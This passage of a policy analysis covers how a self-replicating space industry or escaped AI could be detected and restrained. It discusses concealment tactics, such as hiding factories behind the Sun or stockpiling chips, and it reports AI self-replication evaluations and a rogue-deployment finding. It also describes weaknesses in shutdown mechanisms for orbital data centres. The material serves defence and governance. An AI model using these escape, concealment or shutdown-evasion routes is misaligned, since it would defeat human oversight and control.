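A one-megawatt plant gives off a thousandth as much heat, so it matches an asteroid about 32 metres wide. In *NEOMOD 3*, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) estimate that 6.5 million near-Earth asteroids are wider than 10 metres, and that below 50 metres the number wider than a given width is inversely proportional to that width raised to a power between 2.5 and 2.8. Between 260,000 and 365,000 should therefore be wider than 32 metres. ESA's *Newsletter February 2026* (2026) puts the number of known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes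 at 40,792. Many of these are smaller than 32 metres, so by these estimates astronomers have found less than 16 per cent of the asteroids above that width.

| Heat given off | Width of a matching asteroid | Share of such asteroids found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 1 kilometre | 88–95% |
| 27 megawatts | 165 metres | Roughly 40% |
| 1 megawatt | 32 metres | Under 16% |

The middle row gives the electrical output of the 100-ton seed in the earlier growth estimates, and its percentage comes from counts of asteroids wider than 140 metres. The seed would reach one gigawatt after about five doublings, when it would still be 14 doublings from matching humanity's power use. Detection at one gigawatt would therefore come long before the owner could use the energy to coerce anyone on Earth, but perhaps too late for a rival that wanted an equal share of space.

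It is an error to treat these percentages as the chance of finding a new factory quickly, because astronomers built the catalogues over decades. A natural asteroid that they miss on one pass will come round again, but a new plant could double several times before a survey recorded it. An estimate that gives a chance of detection but no time limit is a sign of this error.

A plant might also sit on an asteroid that is already in the catalogue, in which case someone would have to notice that the asteroid was too warm. An extra gigawatt would double the heat from an asteroid one kilometre wide but add only 1 per cent to the heat from one ten kilometres wide. Solar collectors would make the plant easier to find, because cells that turn a fifth of the sunlight into power also give off up to four gigawatts of heat for each gigawatt they supply.

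Two new observatories will make detection more likely. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile surveys the whole southern sky in visible light. The website Live in the Future cites a simulation in which Rubin's ten-year survey brings the asteroid catalogue to 91 per cent completeness above one kilometre and 72 per cent above 140 metres. NASA's NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope due to launch in 2027, will measure heat directly. Mainzer (2023) describes a five-year survey to find most asteroids wider than 140 metres. According to *The Sensitivity of NEO Surveyor to Low-Perihelion Asteroids* (2024), the telescope should find over 90 per cent of objects a few hundred metres wide but only a small share of those 50 metres wide. The new observatories could therefore help find an industry that had grown a little beyond its seed, but probably not a one-megawatt pilot plant.

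Telescope surveys still cover some orbits poorly. Deienno and colleagues found that one of the most productive survey telescopes, in Arizona, tends to miss objects on elongated, tilted orbits that are mostly closer to the Sun than Earth is. A builder would have reason to work in the same region because sunlight is stronger there.

Unlike on an asteroid, a factory on the Moon would be undetectable to a telescope measuring the body's total heat, because the Moon gives off about 11 million gigawatts. An orbiter with a thermal camera would detect it. During the lunar night the ground radiates about 6 watts per square metre, whereas a one-gigawatt plant spread over a square kilometre would radiate 1,000. NASA has had an instrument in lunar orbit since 2009 that maps surface heat. Concealment on the Moon would therefore work mainly against countries that had no orbiter and no access to anyone else's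 data.

### Posing as an asteroid miner

The writer who proposed the three stages of competition suggests that a first mover could pose as an asteroid miner for years. Its thin collectors would be almost invisible from Earth when edge-on, or it could build on the far side of the Sun, where glare would hide the work. If anyone noticed the collectors, the owner could say they only powered the mine. The writer is about 20 per cent confident that someone could do this, and thinks the concealment would not last long, though a short time might be enough.

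A collector in the main asteroid belt, 2.5 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, would lose at least 60 per cent of its power by staying edge-on to Earth. Viewed from there, Earth and the Sun lie in nearly the same direction, so turning the collector's edge towards Earth also turns its face away from the Sun. It would lose almost all of its power whenever Earth passed between it and the Sun.

Hiding behind the Sun would work better. An asteroid that orbits 10 per cent farther from the Sun than Earth does takes about seven and a half years to drift once around the Sun relative to Earth. For about three and a half of those years, it appears within 45 degrees of the Sun in the sky, closer to the Sun than NEO Surveyor will observe. An industry that doubled every year would grow about elevenfold before coming back into view. A spacecraft stationed elsewhere around the Sun could watch this region.

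One critic argues that the project is too large to hide, because most of the necessary technology does not exist and developing it quickly would take a joint research effort larger than the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project partly supports this. It employed more than 100,000 people, and the American public did not know its purpose, but Soviet spies learned of it. Advanced AI could reduce the number of people who might leak the secret, though a developer would still need factories, test sites and launches.

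The critic is probably right that nobody could hide the activity, but a company would not need to, because it could mine and manufacture legally in the open and conceal only its purpose. There may not even be a secret plan for a spy to find, because in the asteroid-mining scenario the directors might decide to exploit the company's dominance only after they had it.

### Telling a mine from the start of a breakout

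Since the purpose may be hidden or undecided, an assessor has to judge a site by what it is becoming able to do. The first sign is that it makes collectors or machine parts from local material. An inspector can estimate how much it makes by comparing the growth in equipment with the cargo delivered:

share made locally = 1 − (mass delivered ÷ mass of new equipment)

The next sign is a site that keeps doubling its capacity while its deliveries from Earth fall. Either change alone could come from an ordinary mine, since any successful young mine may double in size, and deliveries fall when a mine is finished. The two together are much harder to explain that way.

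Suppose a company's site develops as follows, with heat output of 0.1 megawatts for each ton of equipment.

| Year | Tons delivered | Tons of new equipment | Share made locally | Heat in megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 125 | 20% | 23 |
| 3 | 80 | 200 | 60% | 43 |
| 4 | 40 | 400 | 90% | 83 |

In year two, an outsider would see a mine that had doubled in size while receiving the same deliveries. This might mean only that it had begun making its own brackets and frames. By year four, it would have nearly doubled again while receiving half the previous year's deliveries. If an assessor then waited for its heat output to reach one gigawatt, the mine would double more than three more times in the meantime.

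The formula becomes less useful near breakout, because a site's last imports are likely to be chips, which add little to the mass delivered. An inspector needs to know what is in the cargo to judge whether the site still depends on imported chips. If one large delivery of chips is followed by several years of small ones, the site may be using a stockpile rather than making its own.

Observers can also compare what a site sells with what it keeps. A mine normally sells its water, metal or fuel, whereas an industry heading for breakout uses most of its output to make more equipment. Young companies also reinvest heavily, so this sign is stronger when the owner turns down profitable orders to keep building.

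### Registration and shared monitoring

International rules require states to disclose very little of this information. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, a state that launches an object into Earth orbit or beyond must give the United Nations the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's "general function". It must do this "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. The function can be a stock phrase. For many military satellites, the United States has used one about practical applications such as weather or communications. States do not have to report an object's cargo, its power or any later change in what it does.

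For self-replicating industry, the largest gap is that the convention covers objects that someone launches. A collector made from asteroid material and left in orbit beside the asteroid was never launched in the ordinary sense, so lawyers could dispute whether anyone had to register it. The UN register might list the original seed but nothing the seed had built.

The Outer Space Treaty gives its members a limited right of inspection. They may visit one another's stations and equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies if they give reasonable notice and access is reciprocal. A country with no base of its own might therefore have trouble insisting on a visit. The right also does not cover collectors orbiting the Sun.

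Proposals for shared monitoring date back to at least 1978, when France suggested an international satellite agency to check compliance with arms agreements. Neither superpower supported it. *Advancing Space Governance* (Mahns 2025), a United Nations University policy brief, proposes a Global Space Monitoring System, a single platform that would use AI and other technologies to make activity in space more transparent. It also proposes amending the Outer Space Treaty to require more openness about private companies' operations. The amendment may matter more for detecting a breakout, since better tracking would not reveal what a factory makes or imports.

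Political support for more transparency looks weak. *Rethinking Strategic Competition in Space and Space in Strategic Competition* (Wesson, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) summarises an American workshop, which reflects only one side's view. Participants saw Moscow and Beijing as opposed to new forms of transparency, but were more hopeful about managing traffic in low orbit and limiting debris. They also found that American budgets favoured missile warning over space situational awareness. Spending on missile warning improves launch monitoring, which is already the strongest stage of detection.

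Asteroid research offers a more promising model. Observatories around the world send their sightings to the Minor Planet Center, which publishes them. The center had received nearly 500 million by August 2025. Survey teams could also report any known asteroid that became warmer or brighter than sunlight could explain, without needing permission from whoever was building there.

### False alarms and missed signs

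Automatic reports of that kind would include mistakes, and a false report of a breakout might do harm. The Minor Planet Center made a harmless mistake in January 2025, when it announced a new near-Earth asteroid that was actually the Tesla car SpaceX had launched in 2018. It withdrew the announcement within a day.

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose inspectors review 1,000 mines, ten of which are heading for breakout, using a test that flags 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the ordinary mines. The test would catch nine of the ten but also flag about 50 ordinary mines, so an alarm would have only a 15 per cent chance of being correct. If only one mine in 1,000 were heading for breakout, the chance would be under 2 per cent. Because there are no mines in space yet, nobody knows the real proportion, and an assessor should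 repeat the calculation with several different values.

A second test with the same error rates would leave about eight real cases and two or three false ones, raising the share of correct alarms to about three-quarters. However, inspectors would miss two real cases instead of one. The improvement also depends on the tests failing for different reasons. Any expanding mine would trigger tests of both heat and collector area, so it is better to pair heat with a cargo list.

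Repeating a review helps only if its mistakes change from year to year. Three independent reviews that each missed 10 per cent of real cases would together miss one in 1,000. But if inspectors missed a site because it was behind the Sun, they would probably miss it again the next year. Repeated reviews that find nothing are therefore weak evidence that no site exists, until inspectors have checked whether their instruments could have seen one.

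The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what follows an alarm. An alarm that is right 15 per cent of the time could justify asking for a cargo list or a visit, but it would be a very poor basis for an attack.

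## Using launch sites, supplies and licences on Earth to stop a seizure

A government that suspects a coming breakout can stop the next delivery, a step between asking for a cargo list and attacking. This works only until breakout, so the value of any control on Earth depends on how long the space industry needs parts from Earth and how much of that time is left when someone decides to act.

| Stage | What the industry still needs from Earth | What would stop its growth |
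|---|---|---|
| Before the first launch | Everything | Refusing money, parts, licences or a launch |
| First machines at work | Heavy parts, electronics, repairs | Stopping launches |
| Most mass made locally | Chips and a few special parts | Stopping chips, once any stockpile runs out |
| Breakout, with operators on Earth | Commands | Cutting the radio link |
| Breakout, without operators | Nothing | Nothing on Earth |

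In Metzger and colleagues' model, the space industry needs deliveries from Earth for about 20 years. But NASA's 100-ton seed factory design included a chip plant. If it worked as designed, it would stop needing deliveries soon after landing, and only controls before launch would matter. An assessor should therefore check what the first shipments contain before counting them.

### Where the narrow points are

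Forethought's Fin Moorhouse says that access to space has no "Gibraltar-style" chokepoint. A fleet can close a strait, but rockets can leave Earth in many directions. Access is easier to block on the ground, where a few sites, companies and regulators handle nearly everything that goes up. The replacement times below are rough judgements.

| Control point | How few there are | Time to replace | Who controls it | Time to close |
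|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch sites for heavy rockets | A handful in each space power | One to several years | Host government | Hours |
| Engines and heavy rockets | A few makers in each country | About ten years | Maker's government | Days, but finished rockets can still fly |
| Propellant | Many suppliers | Weeks to months | Host government | Days |
| Advanced chips | One leading maker, one maker of the best printing machines | Ten years or more | Taiwan, the Netherlands, the United States | Days, but stockpiles last |
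| Robots | Many makers, few suppliers of precision gearboxes | Years | Mainly China and Japan | Weeks |
| Ground stations | Many for low orbit, few large dishes for deep space | Months to two years | Host governments | Hours |
| Finance and insurance | Many | Weeks, or no time for an owner with cash | Financial regulators | Hours |
| Launch and payload licences | One main regulator in each country | No legal substitute at home | Host government | Hours |

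No single control is best on every measure. A government can close a launch site or refuse a licence within hours, which stops the next shipment. Chips take far longer to replace, but they are light and easy to store, so a ban on selling them may have no effect for years. Propellant is the weakest control because Starship's is made mainly from natural gas and oxygen from the air.

A stockpile can protect a buyer when a supplier cuts it off. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it stopped supplying rocket engines to American companies. The Atlas V rocket kept flying because its owner already had every engine it needed. The Antares rocket had engines for only two more flights, after which its owner had to buy launches from SpaceX. Reusable rockets make cutting off engines even less effective, because an owner with a working fleet can fly for years without new ones.

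Control over launch sites is getting weaker as traffic grows. The United States made 19 launches in 2013, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White House Policy Sets Goal of Supporting 1,000 Rocket Launches a Year* (2026), and 193 in 2025, according to Via Satellite's *White House Targets Support for 1,000 Launches Per Year by 2030* (2026). In August, the White House's *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026) ordered that American ranges be able to support more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030. It also directed officials to look for new launch sites and explore mobile launch equipment.

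Landing one 100-ton seed on the Moon takes about ten Starship flights. That would have been half of the year's American launches in 2013, but it would be only 1 or 2 per cent of the traffic at 1,000 launches and reentries a year.

A single launch can also come with very little notice. *Trump signs new national space policy to enable 1,000 US rocket launches* reports that Firefly Aerospace launched a military satellite at 27 hours' notice in 2023 and that Rocket Lab launched another within 17 hours this June. Those were small rockets, and a campaign to land a seed would take longer, but a control that needs months of discussion would still come too late to stop it.

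### Payload review in the United States

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Governments must authorise and continually supervise those activities, as Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026) explains. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial launches and reviews what they carry.

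*Payload review and determination* (eCFR) requires an applicant to describe the payload's function, size, weight, composition, owners, hazardous contents, planned orbits, encryption, expected lifespan and "intended operations". The FAA consults the Defense and State Departments, among others, and approves the payload if the launch would not endanger public safety, property, national security, foreign policy or the country's international obligations. FAA guidance (2023) describes the approval criteria as "not detailed", so officials have a lot of discretion.

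Applicants don't have to state whether a payload can copy itself, what share of its own parts it can make, what it would still need from Earth, or who could shut it down. The item on intended operations comes closest to covering these questions. But the rule also lets the FAA demand any other information it needs for its decision, so the FAA could start asking them without a new law.

For now, the guidance is more specific about contamination. A company that lands near a lunar pole, where there may be ice, should list the organic substances on board. Three nuclear agencies also review any payload that carries more than a little nuclear material. A solar-powered factory would not face those three reviews, no matter how fast it could grow.

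Even with better questions, the review would have gaps. Like the UN register, it would not cover machines that other machines built on the Moon. Its tests are also designed to protect American interests, and officials might decide that an American company's dominance of space would serve those interests. The FAA makes no judgement on payloads that the US government owns or operates.

The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) acknowledges a further gap, since Congress has not given existing regulators power over manufacturing in space, orbital computing or lunar operations. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) notes that several Congresses and administrations have failed to agree on how to fill it.

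The office proposes a voluntary certificate. The office would have to approve an application within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagreed, unless it found that the applicant would probably break its commitments or that the mission could harm national security, foreign relations or safety. An objecting agency would have to show that the risk was "specific and compelling" and that no less restrictive measure would deal with it. An official who feared that a lunar factory might give its owner dominance in 20 years would struggle to meet that test. After approval, supervision could consist of occasional statements from the company, though the company would have to report important changes in its mission or ownership.

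Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Breaking Defense that the certification plan adds bureaucracy and gives agencies almost unlimited freedom to raise concerns, so some companies may see no value in applying. Those could include the companies an assessor most wants to hear from. The Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification* reports that the office chose four companies for a trial in November and has published a draft application form for comment. Adding a question about self-replication would be easiest now, before the form is final.

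Other changes are meant to speed up licensing. In July the FAA proposed waiving requirements under 13 mostly environmental laws, though Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* that the national security and foreign policy tests would stay. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions to Accelerate Commercial* lists changes to electronic filing and safety analyses. In *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, Ryan (2026) expects a broader overhaul of licensing in 2027. Faster paperwork does not by itself weaken the payload review, but at 1,000 launches and reentries a year, officials would have to handle nearly three a day.

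### China's rules

China licenses civil launches under interim measures from 2002. Applicants must apply nine months before the planned launch and show that the project does not endanger national security, damage national interests or conflict with China's foreign policy and treaties. These tests are as broad as the American ones and also concern harm to the country issuing the licence.

The main difference is that in China one part of the state is often licensing another. State-owned companies make most of the country's launches, largely from sites run by the armed forces. Licensing is therefore a useful check on a private startup but a poor one on the state's own plans.

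### What earlier controls achieved

Under the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, member states restrict exports of large rockets and their parts. In the early 1990s, American pressure led Russia to drop a plan to give India the technology for an advanced rocket engine. Russia sold India finished engines instead, and India first flew its own successfully in 2014. The restrictions delayed India's own engine by about 20 years but did not stop India from launching rockets. They were less effective against North Korea, which put a satellite in orbit in 2012 despite heavy sanctions.

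Strict export controls also encourage other countries to make substitutes. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* argues that the United States went further than the regime required and for decades refused sales even to close allies. Foreign companies now advertise products as free of American export restrictions. The White House has ordered an update of the controls by 18 December to make it easier to sell launch technology to allies. If more countries had good rockets, a seizure by any one of them would be harder, but there would also be more launch sites to watch.

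Controls on chips have had quicker and more mixed results. In 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Huawei had stockpiled chips, but its phone business still shrank sharply. Three years later it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China on foreign machines that the manufacturer already had. Since 2022, broader American rules have restricted sales to China of AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese companies responded partly by using chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported a new rule requiring licences for chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

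Nuclear safeguards show that inspection can give other governments years of warning about a weapons programme, though they may still fail to stop it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare the nuclear material at a site with the owner's records. Before 1991 they checked mainly the sites that states declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside them. States then agreed to give inspectors wider rights of access. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. A deal froze the country's reactor from 1994, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

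A similar system for lunar industry could count chips from the factory to the landing site. Inspections would have to be frequent, because an industry that doubles every year would be twice as large by the next annual visit.

### Who is restraining whom

These tools are strongest when a government restrains its own company. It can refuse a licence, close the airspace or deny use of a federal launch range. They are harder to use when the government depends on the company, as the United States does on SpaceX, which made 85 per cent of American launches in 2025. A long grounding can disrupt launches for years. According to CSET, after the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, American launches fell to about two a quarter and took three years to return to near the earlier average.

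A government can avoid most of that harm by refusing one kind of cargo and letting the company's other launches continue. For example, it could block chip-making equipment bound for the Moon but still allow launches of military satellites. An assessment that treats grounding the whole company as the only option understates the government's power.

A company might try to launch from another country. In 2017 American regulators refused the startup Swarm Technologies permission for four tiny satellites because they might be too hard to track. Swarm launched them on an Indian rocket anyway and later paid a $900,000 fine. American law covers launches by US citizens anywhere in the world, but a payload on a foreign company's rocket can escape the FAA's review. A fine of that size would not deter someone who expected to own much of the solar system, so the government would also need the launching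 country's help.

When a coalition tries to restrain a state, licences are useless and the coalition has to rely on restricting exports. It must include all the suppliers of at least one part that the target cannot soon make itself. Chips are the best candidate today. Withholding rockets would work against most countries but not against the United States, China or Russia, which build their own. The coalition also has to hold together while its members lose sales, and the target will start looking for substitutes as soon as it expects a ban.

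A state that controlled its own licensing, funding, supplies and launch sites would leave foreign governments with almost nothing to withhold. No state is fully in that position yet, since even the United States depends on chips from Taiwan and on machines from the Netherlands used to make chips. But a state could buy years of supplies before anyone objected. The remaining checks would be domestic, such as a legislature refusing to fund the plan or officials revealing it, and these work only if the government is still subject to them.

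### Worked example: cutting off a seed that imports 5 per cent

A 100-ton seed industry doubles in mass every year and imports 5 per cent of the mass of its new equipment. Before supplies from Earth are cut off, its owner lands an extra 100 tons of imported parts, enough for 2,000 tons of new equipment. If the stockpile runs out before the industry can make these parts itself, growth stalls until it can.

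A larger industry should learn faster because the equipment it needs for learning would be a smaller share of its mass. Metzger and colleagues' model requires 80 tons of construction equipment for dust-free laboratories, which would be a fifth of a 400-ton industry but only 0.3 per cent of a 25,600-ton one. The learning times in the table are assumptions that reflect this difference. The example ignores wear.

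| Supplies stop after | Size of industry in tons | Years the stockpile lasts | Years to make the missing parts | Years without growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 doublings | 400 | 2.6 | 6 | 3.4 |
| 4 doublings | 1,600 | 1.2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 8 doublings | 25,600 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.9 |

If a rival is one year behind the leader and both double yearly, the leader would win 67 per cent of the combined total without a cut-off. A cut-off after two doublings would reduce the leader's share to 16 per cent, and one after eight doublings would reduce it to 35 per cent.

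Partial substitution greatly weakens the control. If the industry could cut its import share from 5 per cent to 1 per cent as soon as supplies stopped, the same stockpile would support five times as much growth. The stalls would shrink to between 1.1 and 1.5 years, and the leader would keep between 41 and 48 per cent. An estimate that only multiplies the import share by the industry's size leaves out this effect, because it includes neither stockpiles nor substitutes.

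Anyone who sees the cargo lists should be able to spot the stockpile. In its first two years the industry adds 300 tons of equipment, which requires 15 tons of imports, but it receives 115 tons and so stockpiles 100. An inspector who compared only total deliveries with new equipment would conclude that the site made 62 per cent of its equipment locally, when it actually made 95 per cent.

A licence could limit the owner to six months' supply. The stall would then last 5.5 years after two doublings and 3.5 years after four. The limit would have to count chips separately from other cargo. If chips were the only import and made up one part in 2,000 of the mass of new equipment, 100 tons of them would be enough for a 400-ton industry to double almost nine more times.

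## Keeping AI systems from escaping human reach in space

Licences and supply limits restrain owners, who have offices, staff and bank accounts, but may fail if an owner loses control of its machines. An AI system with goals its makers did not intend could establish itself in space, where people cannot easily follow, and then grow. Forethought treats AI takeover and races for off-world resources as separate challenges, and safeguards against one may not help with the other. For example, a perfectly obedient AI system would still carry out a seizure that its owner ordered.

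### Who has argued this, and what they assume

In one version of this risk, a fault is enough for machines to escape human control. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* recalls the "grey goo" scenario in Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which tiny self-copying machines escape from a laboratory and multiply without limit. The scenario assumes that the machines can make everything they need from whatever is around them.

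Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts that the physicist Frank Tipler, in an argument about aliens, held that a wave of von Neumann's self-replicating probes would be unstoppable. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build such probes and would destroy any it found. Tipler may be right about a wave that has already reached many stars, but that does not show that the first launch would be unstoppable.

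In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that an AI system with no intelligent opponent could itself begin an open-ended colonisation of space by launching a single replicating probe. His argument is therefore about what could follow a takeover, not how a system might escape while people were still resisting.

Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* describes two later versions. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argues that a rational AI system would expand into space to reduce risk, not for conquest or prestige. His argument assumes the system's goals give it a reason to survive for a long time. Ivliev sets a threshold at off-planet industry that can design, make, repair and launch its own hardware, which is far beyond anything that exists today.

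In *escape velocity*, Leicht (2026) assumes only that companies put a large amount of AI computing into orbit. If the system running there stopped responding, a government would have no building to enter and no power station to switch off. This scenario could happen soonest, but without factories in space the satellites would wear out.

### What such a system would need

| Need | Earth | Low orbit | Moon | Main asteroid belt |
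|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Billions, and factories making more | Only those launched from Earth | Only those launched from Earth | Only those launched from Earth |
| Power | Plentiful, but people control it | Nearly constant sunlight | Sunlight, with two-week nights away from the poles | Sunlight about a sixth as strong as at Earth |
| Repair | Technicians and spare parts | No practical way to replace chips | None yet | None yet |
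| Production | The whole world economy | No factories or raw materials | Raw materials, no factories | Raw materials, no factories |
| Transport | None needed | A rocket | A heavy rocket, probably refuelled in orbit | A heavy rocket and a year or more |

Space offers steady sunlight and distance from people, but Earth is better for everything else. An AI system on Earth with money could buy chips and hire technicians, while one in orbit would lose computers every year and could not replace them.

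An escaped AI system may be able to hide better on Earth than in space. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that small AI models may be only months from being able to copy themselves across household devices. The number of copies might take days to double, but nobody could shut them all down from one central point. Such a system would be limited to small models on weak computers, so it could survive more easily than it could do large-scale research.

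As closure rises, distance from people limits an AI system's growth less. Once a lunar industry can make its own chips and robots can repair it, an AI system can get what it needs to grow even far from people. This change need not happen with any single launch. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) suggests starting with partial self-replication and gradually reaching full replication as the infrastructure grows.

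Copies of an AI system could run both on Earth and in space. The system would not need to escape if its owner sent it to the Moon to manage a factory. An assessor who looks only for a break-in or a stolen rocket will miss this case, so it is better to ask which decisions the owner has already handed over to the system.

### What the evaluations have found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models have the skills to copy themselves and keep running. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, set 86 tasks in obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), running them elsewhere and staying in operation. The five models tested did not pose a credible threat of copying themselves in this way, but they succeeded at many parts of the process. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models in the third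 quarter of 2025 were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep access to them.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that some systems had already completed the whole process. The two findings are compatible, because making a full copy in a prepared setting can be easier than completing a single step against real obstacles, such as the identity checks that stopped many of the models in AISI's tests.

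METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It judged that these models could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. METR expected the robustness to improve substantially within months. By October, Zhou and Freeman had found that GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, and stronger models could copy themselves from start to finish. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps.

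All this evidence concerns software that copies itself onto computers people have already built. None of the models had to refine metal, make a chip or repair a robot. It is therefore a mistake to treat "self-replicating AI" as "self-replicating industry", and the sign of this mistake is a forecast that cites these tests but gives no figure for closure.

### Who could shut down an orbital data centre

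The operator can normally shut down an orbital data centre by sending a command, and a government can order the operator to do so. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) describes a gap in the law, but under the Outer Space Treaty the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. The practical gap is larger, since an unprepared government would, Leicht argues, have to choose between shooting down a domestic company's satellites and hoping that the company still obeyed the courts.

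Launch sites would remain a strong point of control, because satellites wear out and their owner has to launch replacements. Leicht expects ground stations to matter less, since an owner can move to a backup site. Closing ground stations would hurt a company that sells computing to customers on Earth, but an AI system acting for itself might not need customers.

A shutdown command also has to reach the AI system it is meant to stop. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) assumes that an orbital data centre runs on its own for 86 minutes of each orbit, which takes about 95 minutes. That leaves around nine minutes of contact. Laser links through other satellites could provide contact for the rest of the orbit, but those satellites would often belong to the data centre's operator. If the operator lost control of its satellites, a shutdown system that relied on them could fail too.

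### How exposed it would be, and for how long

Forethought concludes that orbital data centres would be easier to destroy than those on the ground, because satellites are easy to see and have no bunkers. This advantage shrinks when there are thousands of satellites to destroy. Leicht expects a gigawatt of computing to take about 250 launches, each carrying a few dozen satellites. At 30 per launch, that is 7,500 satellites. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars. At $20 million each, shooting down all the satellites would cost $150 billion, over four times Forethought's middle estimate for building and running the same gigawatt for five years.

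Forethought thinks the defender may have the advantage in such a contest because it can launch replacements in batches. An AI system that had lost its launch provider could not launch replacements, so a government might do better to stop the launches and wait.

The wait would probably last five to ten years. At Forethought's failure rate of 9 per cent a year, 39 per cent of the chips would still work after ten years. The power supply should outlast the chips, because designers would fit extra solar panels to allow for wear. But thrusters like Starlink's are rated for about five years, and a satellite 550 kilometres up that cannot correct its orbit falls within a few more years. A satellite in a higher orbit would stay up longer, but Forethought estimates that between 800 and 1,000 kilometres, radiation would probably degrade the chips within one or two years, even with shielding.

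A declining system could still do harm before it wears out, for example by running cyberattacks or research over any link that people left open. Its decline therefore protects against permanent growth but not against a crisis.

### The effect on stolen weights

Orbital data centres would protect model weights well against spies. Forethought points out that they have no staff to bribe and need no ports that a thief could use. The weak points are the ground stations and the factory before launch. In 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems across Europe by attacking the ground systems of the satellite company Viasat. An operator could reduce the risk by launching the computers without the weights, sending the weights up over an encrypted link and never allowing them back down.

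The same isolation means there are no technicians on site who might notice a problem and shut the computers down. The University of Virginia's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) suggests that physically separate computers in orbit could serve critical national-security work. If armed forces came to rely on them, officials would hesitate longer before ordering a shutdown.

Rules on reliability could have a similar effect. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wants operators to publish how much they depend on ground stations, which would help anyone planning a shutdown. It also wants to make continuity of service mandatory, but that rule would need an exception for authorised shutdowns. Otherwise, it would reward systems that nobody could turn off.

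### Safeguards before and after breakout

The strongest early safeguard is to keep space industry dependent on Earth for a part it cannot make or replace, such as advanced chips. This does not require anyone to understand the AI system's goals. But the safeguard would weaken if the industry stockpiled chips, and it would no longer work once a plant on the Moon could make them.

A separate means of shutdown should have its own radio, power supply and keys, on hardware that the AI system cannot change. Leicht recommends having one in place before companies launch enough computing to be dangerous, perhaps as a *dead man's switch*, which stops the computers unless they keep receiving permission to run. Losing contact would then shut the system down rather than leave it running independently.

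Jamming could falsely trigger a switch that shuts down computers in space unless it receives a valid message each day. Forethought reports that Iranian jamming in 2026 blocked more than 80 per cent of Starlink's data packets at its worst. If operators sent a message every hour and jamming blocked 80 per cent of them at random, all 24 would fail on about 0.5 per cent of days, or roughly once every seven months of constant jamming. Sending a message every ten minutes would almost eliminate these false shutdowns. An enemy could still force a shutdown by blocking every message for a day, so the switch should pause the computers without damaging them.

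Whoever holds the shutdown keys also gains power, so Leicht wants the rules settled in advance. If three independent keyholders each have a 10 per cent chance of failing to act when needed and a 10 per cent chance of ordering a wrongful shutdown, requiring two of them to agree on a shutdown lowers both risks to about 3 per cent.

Limits on unattended replication would let each machine make only a set number of copies before it needed new permission. A fault could remove the limit, and all of the faulty machine's descendants would inherit it. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of losing the limit, 20 doublings from one machine produce about a million copies and a 65 per cent chance of at least one failure. An independent check that caught 99 per cent of faulty copies before anyone switched them on would reduce that chance to about 1 per cent. A limit that depends on a part from Earth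 is safer than one written only in software.

Requiring human approval for each generation would slow growth only slightly if industry doubles yearly. A two-week review before each of 20 doublings would add 40 weeks in total. The delay matters more in a race. If two rivals start out equal and only one waits for reviews, that one would have 37 per cent of their combined industry after 20 years. Reviews are also of little use if the reviewers see only reports written by the system they are reviewing, or if growth continues when they refuse approval.

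Alignment work, which tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, matters more as other safeguards weaken. After breakout without operators on Earth, an AI system's goals may be the only restraint left. Developers should test the system before granting it that independence, including by leaving it to run a mine or factory on Earth for long periods while hidden instruments record what it does. A system that passed might still behave differently on the Moon. An owner could reduce that risk by keeping chip-making on Earth until there were years of evidence from the lunar site.

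### Worked example: supervising the Moon, Mars and the asteroid belt

Centauri Dreams' *the ethics of unintended consequences* (2013) warned that the makers of a distant probe might wait years to learn whether it had obeyed an order. Sending an order and receiving a reply takes from a few seconds to a little over an hour within the inner solar system and the main asteroid belt.

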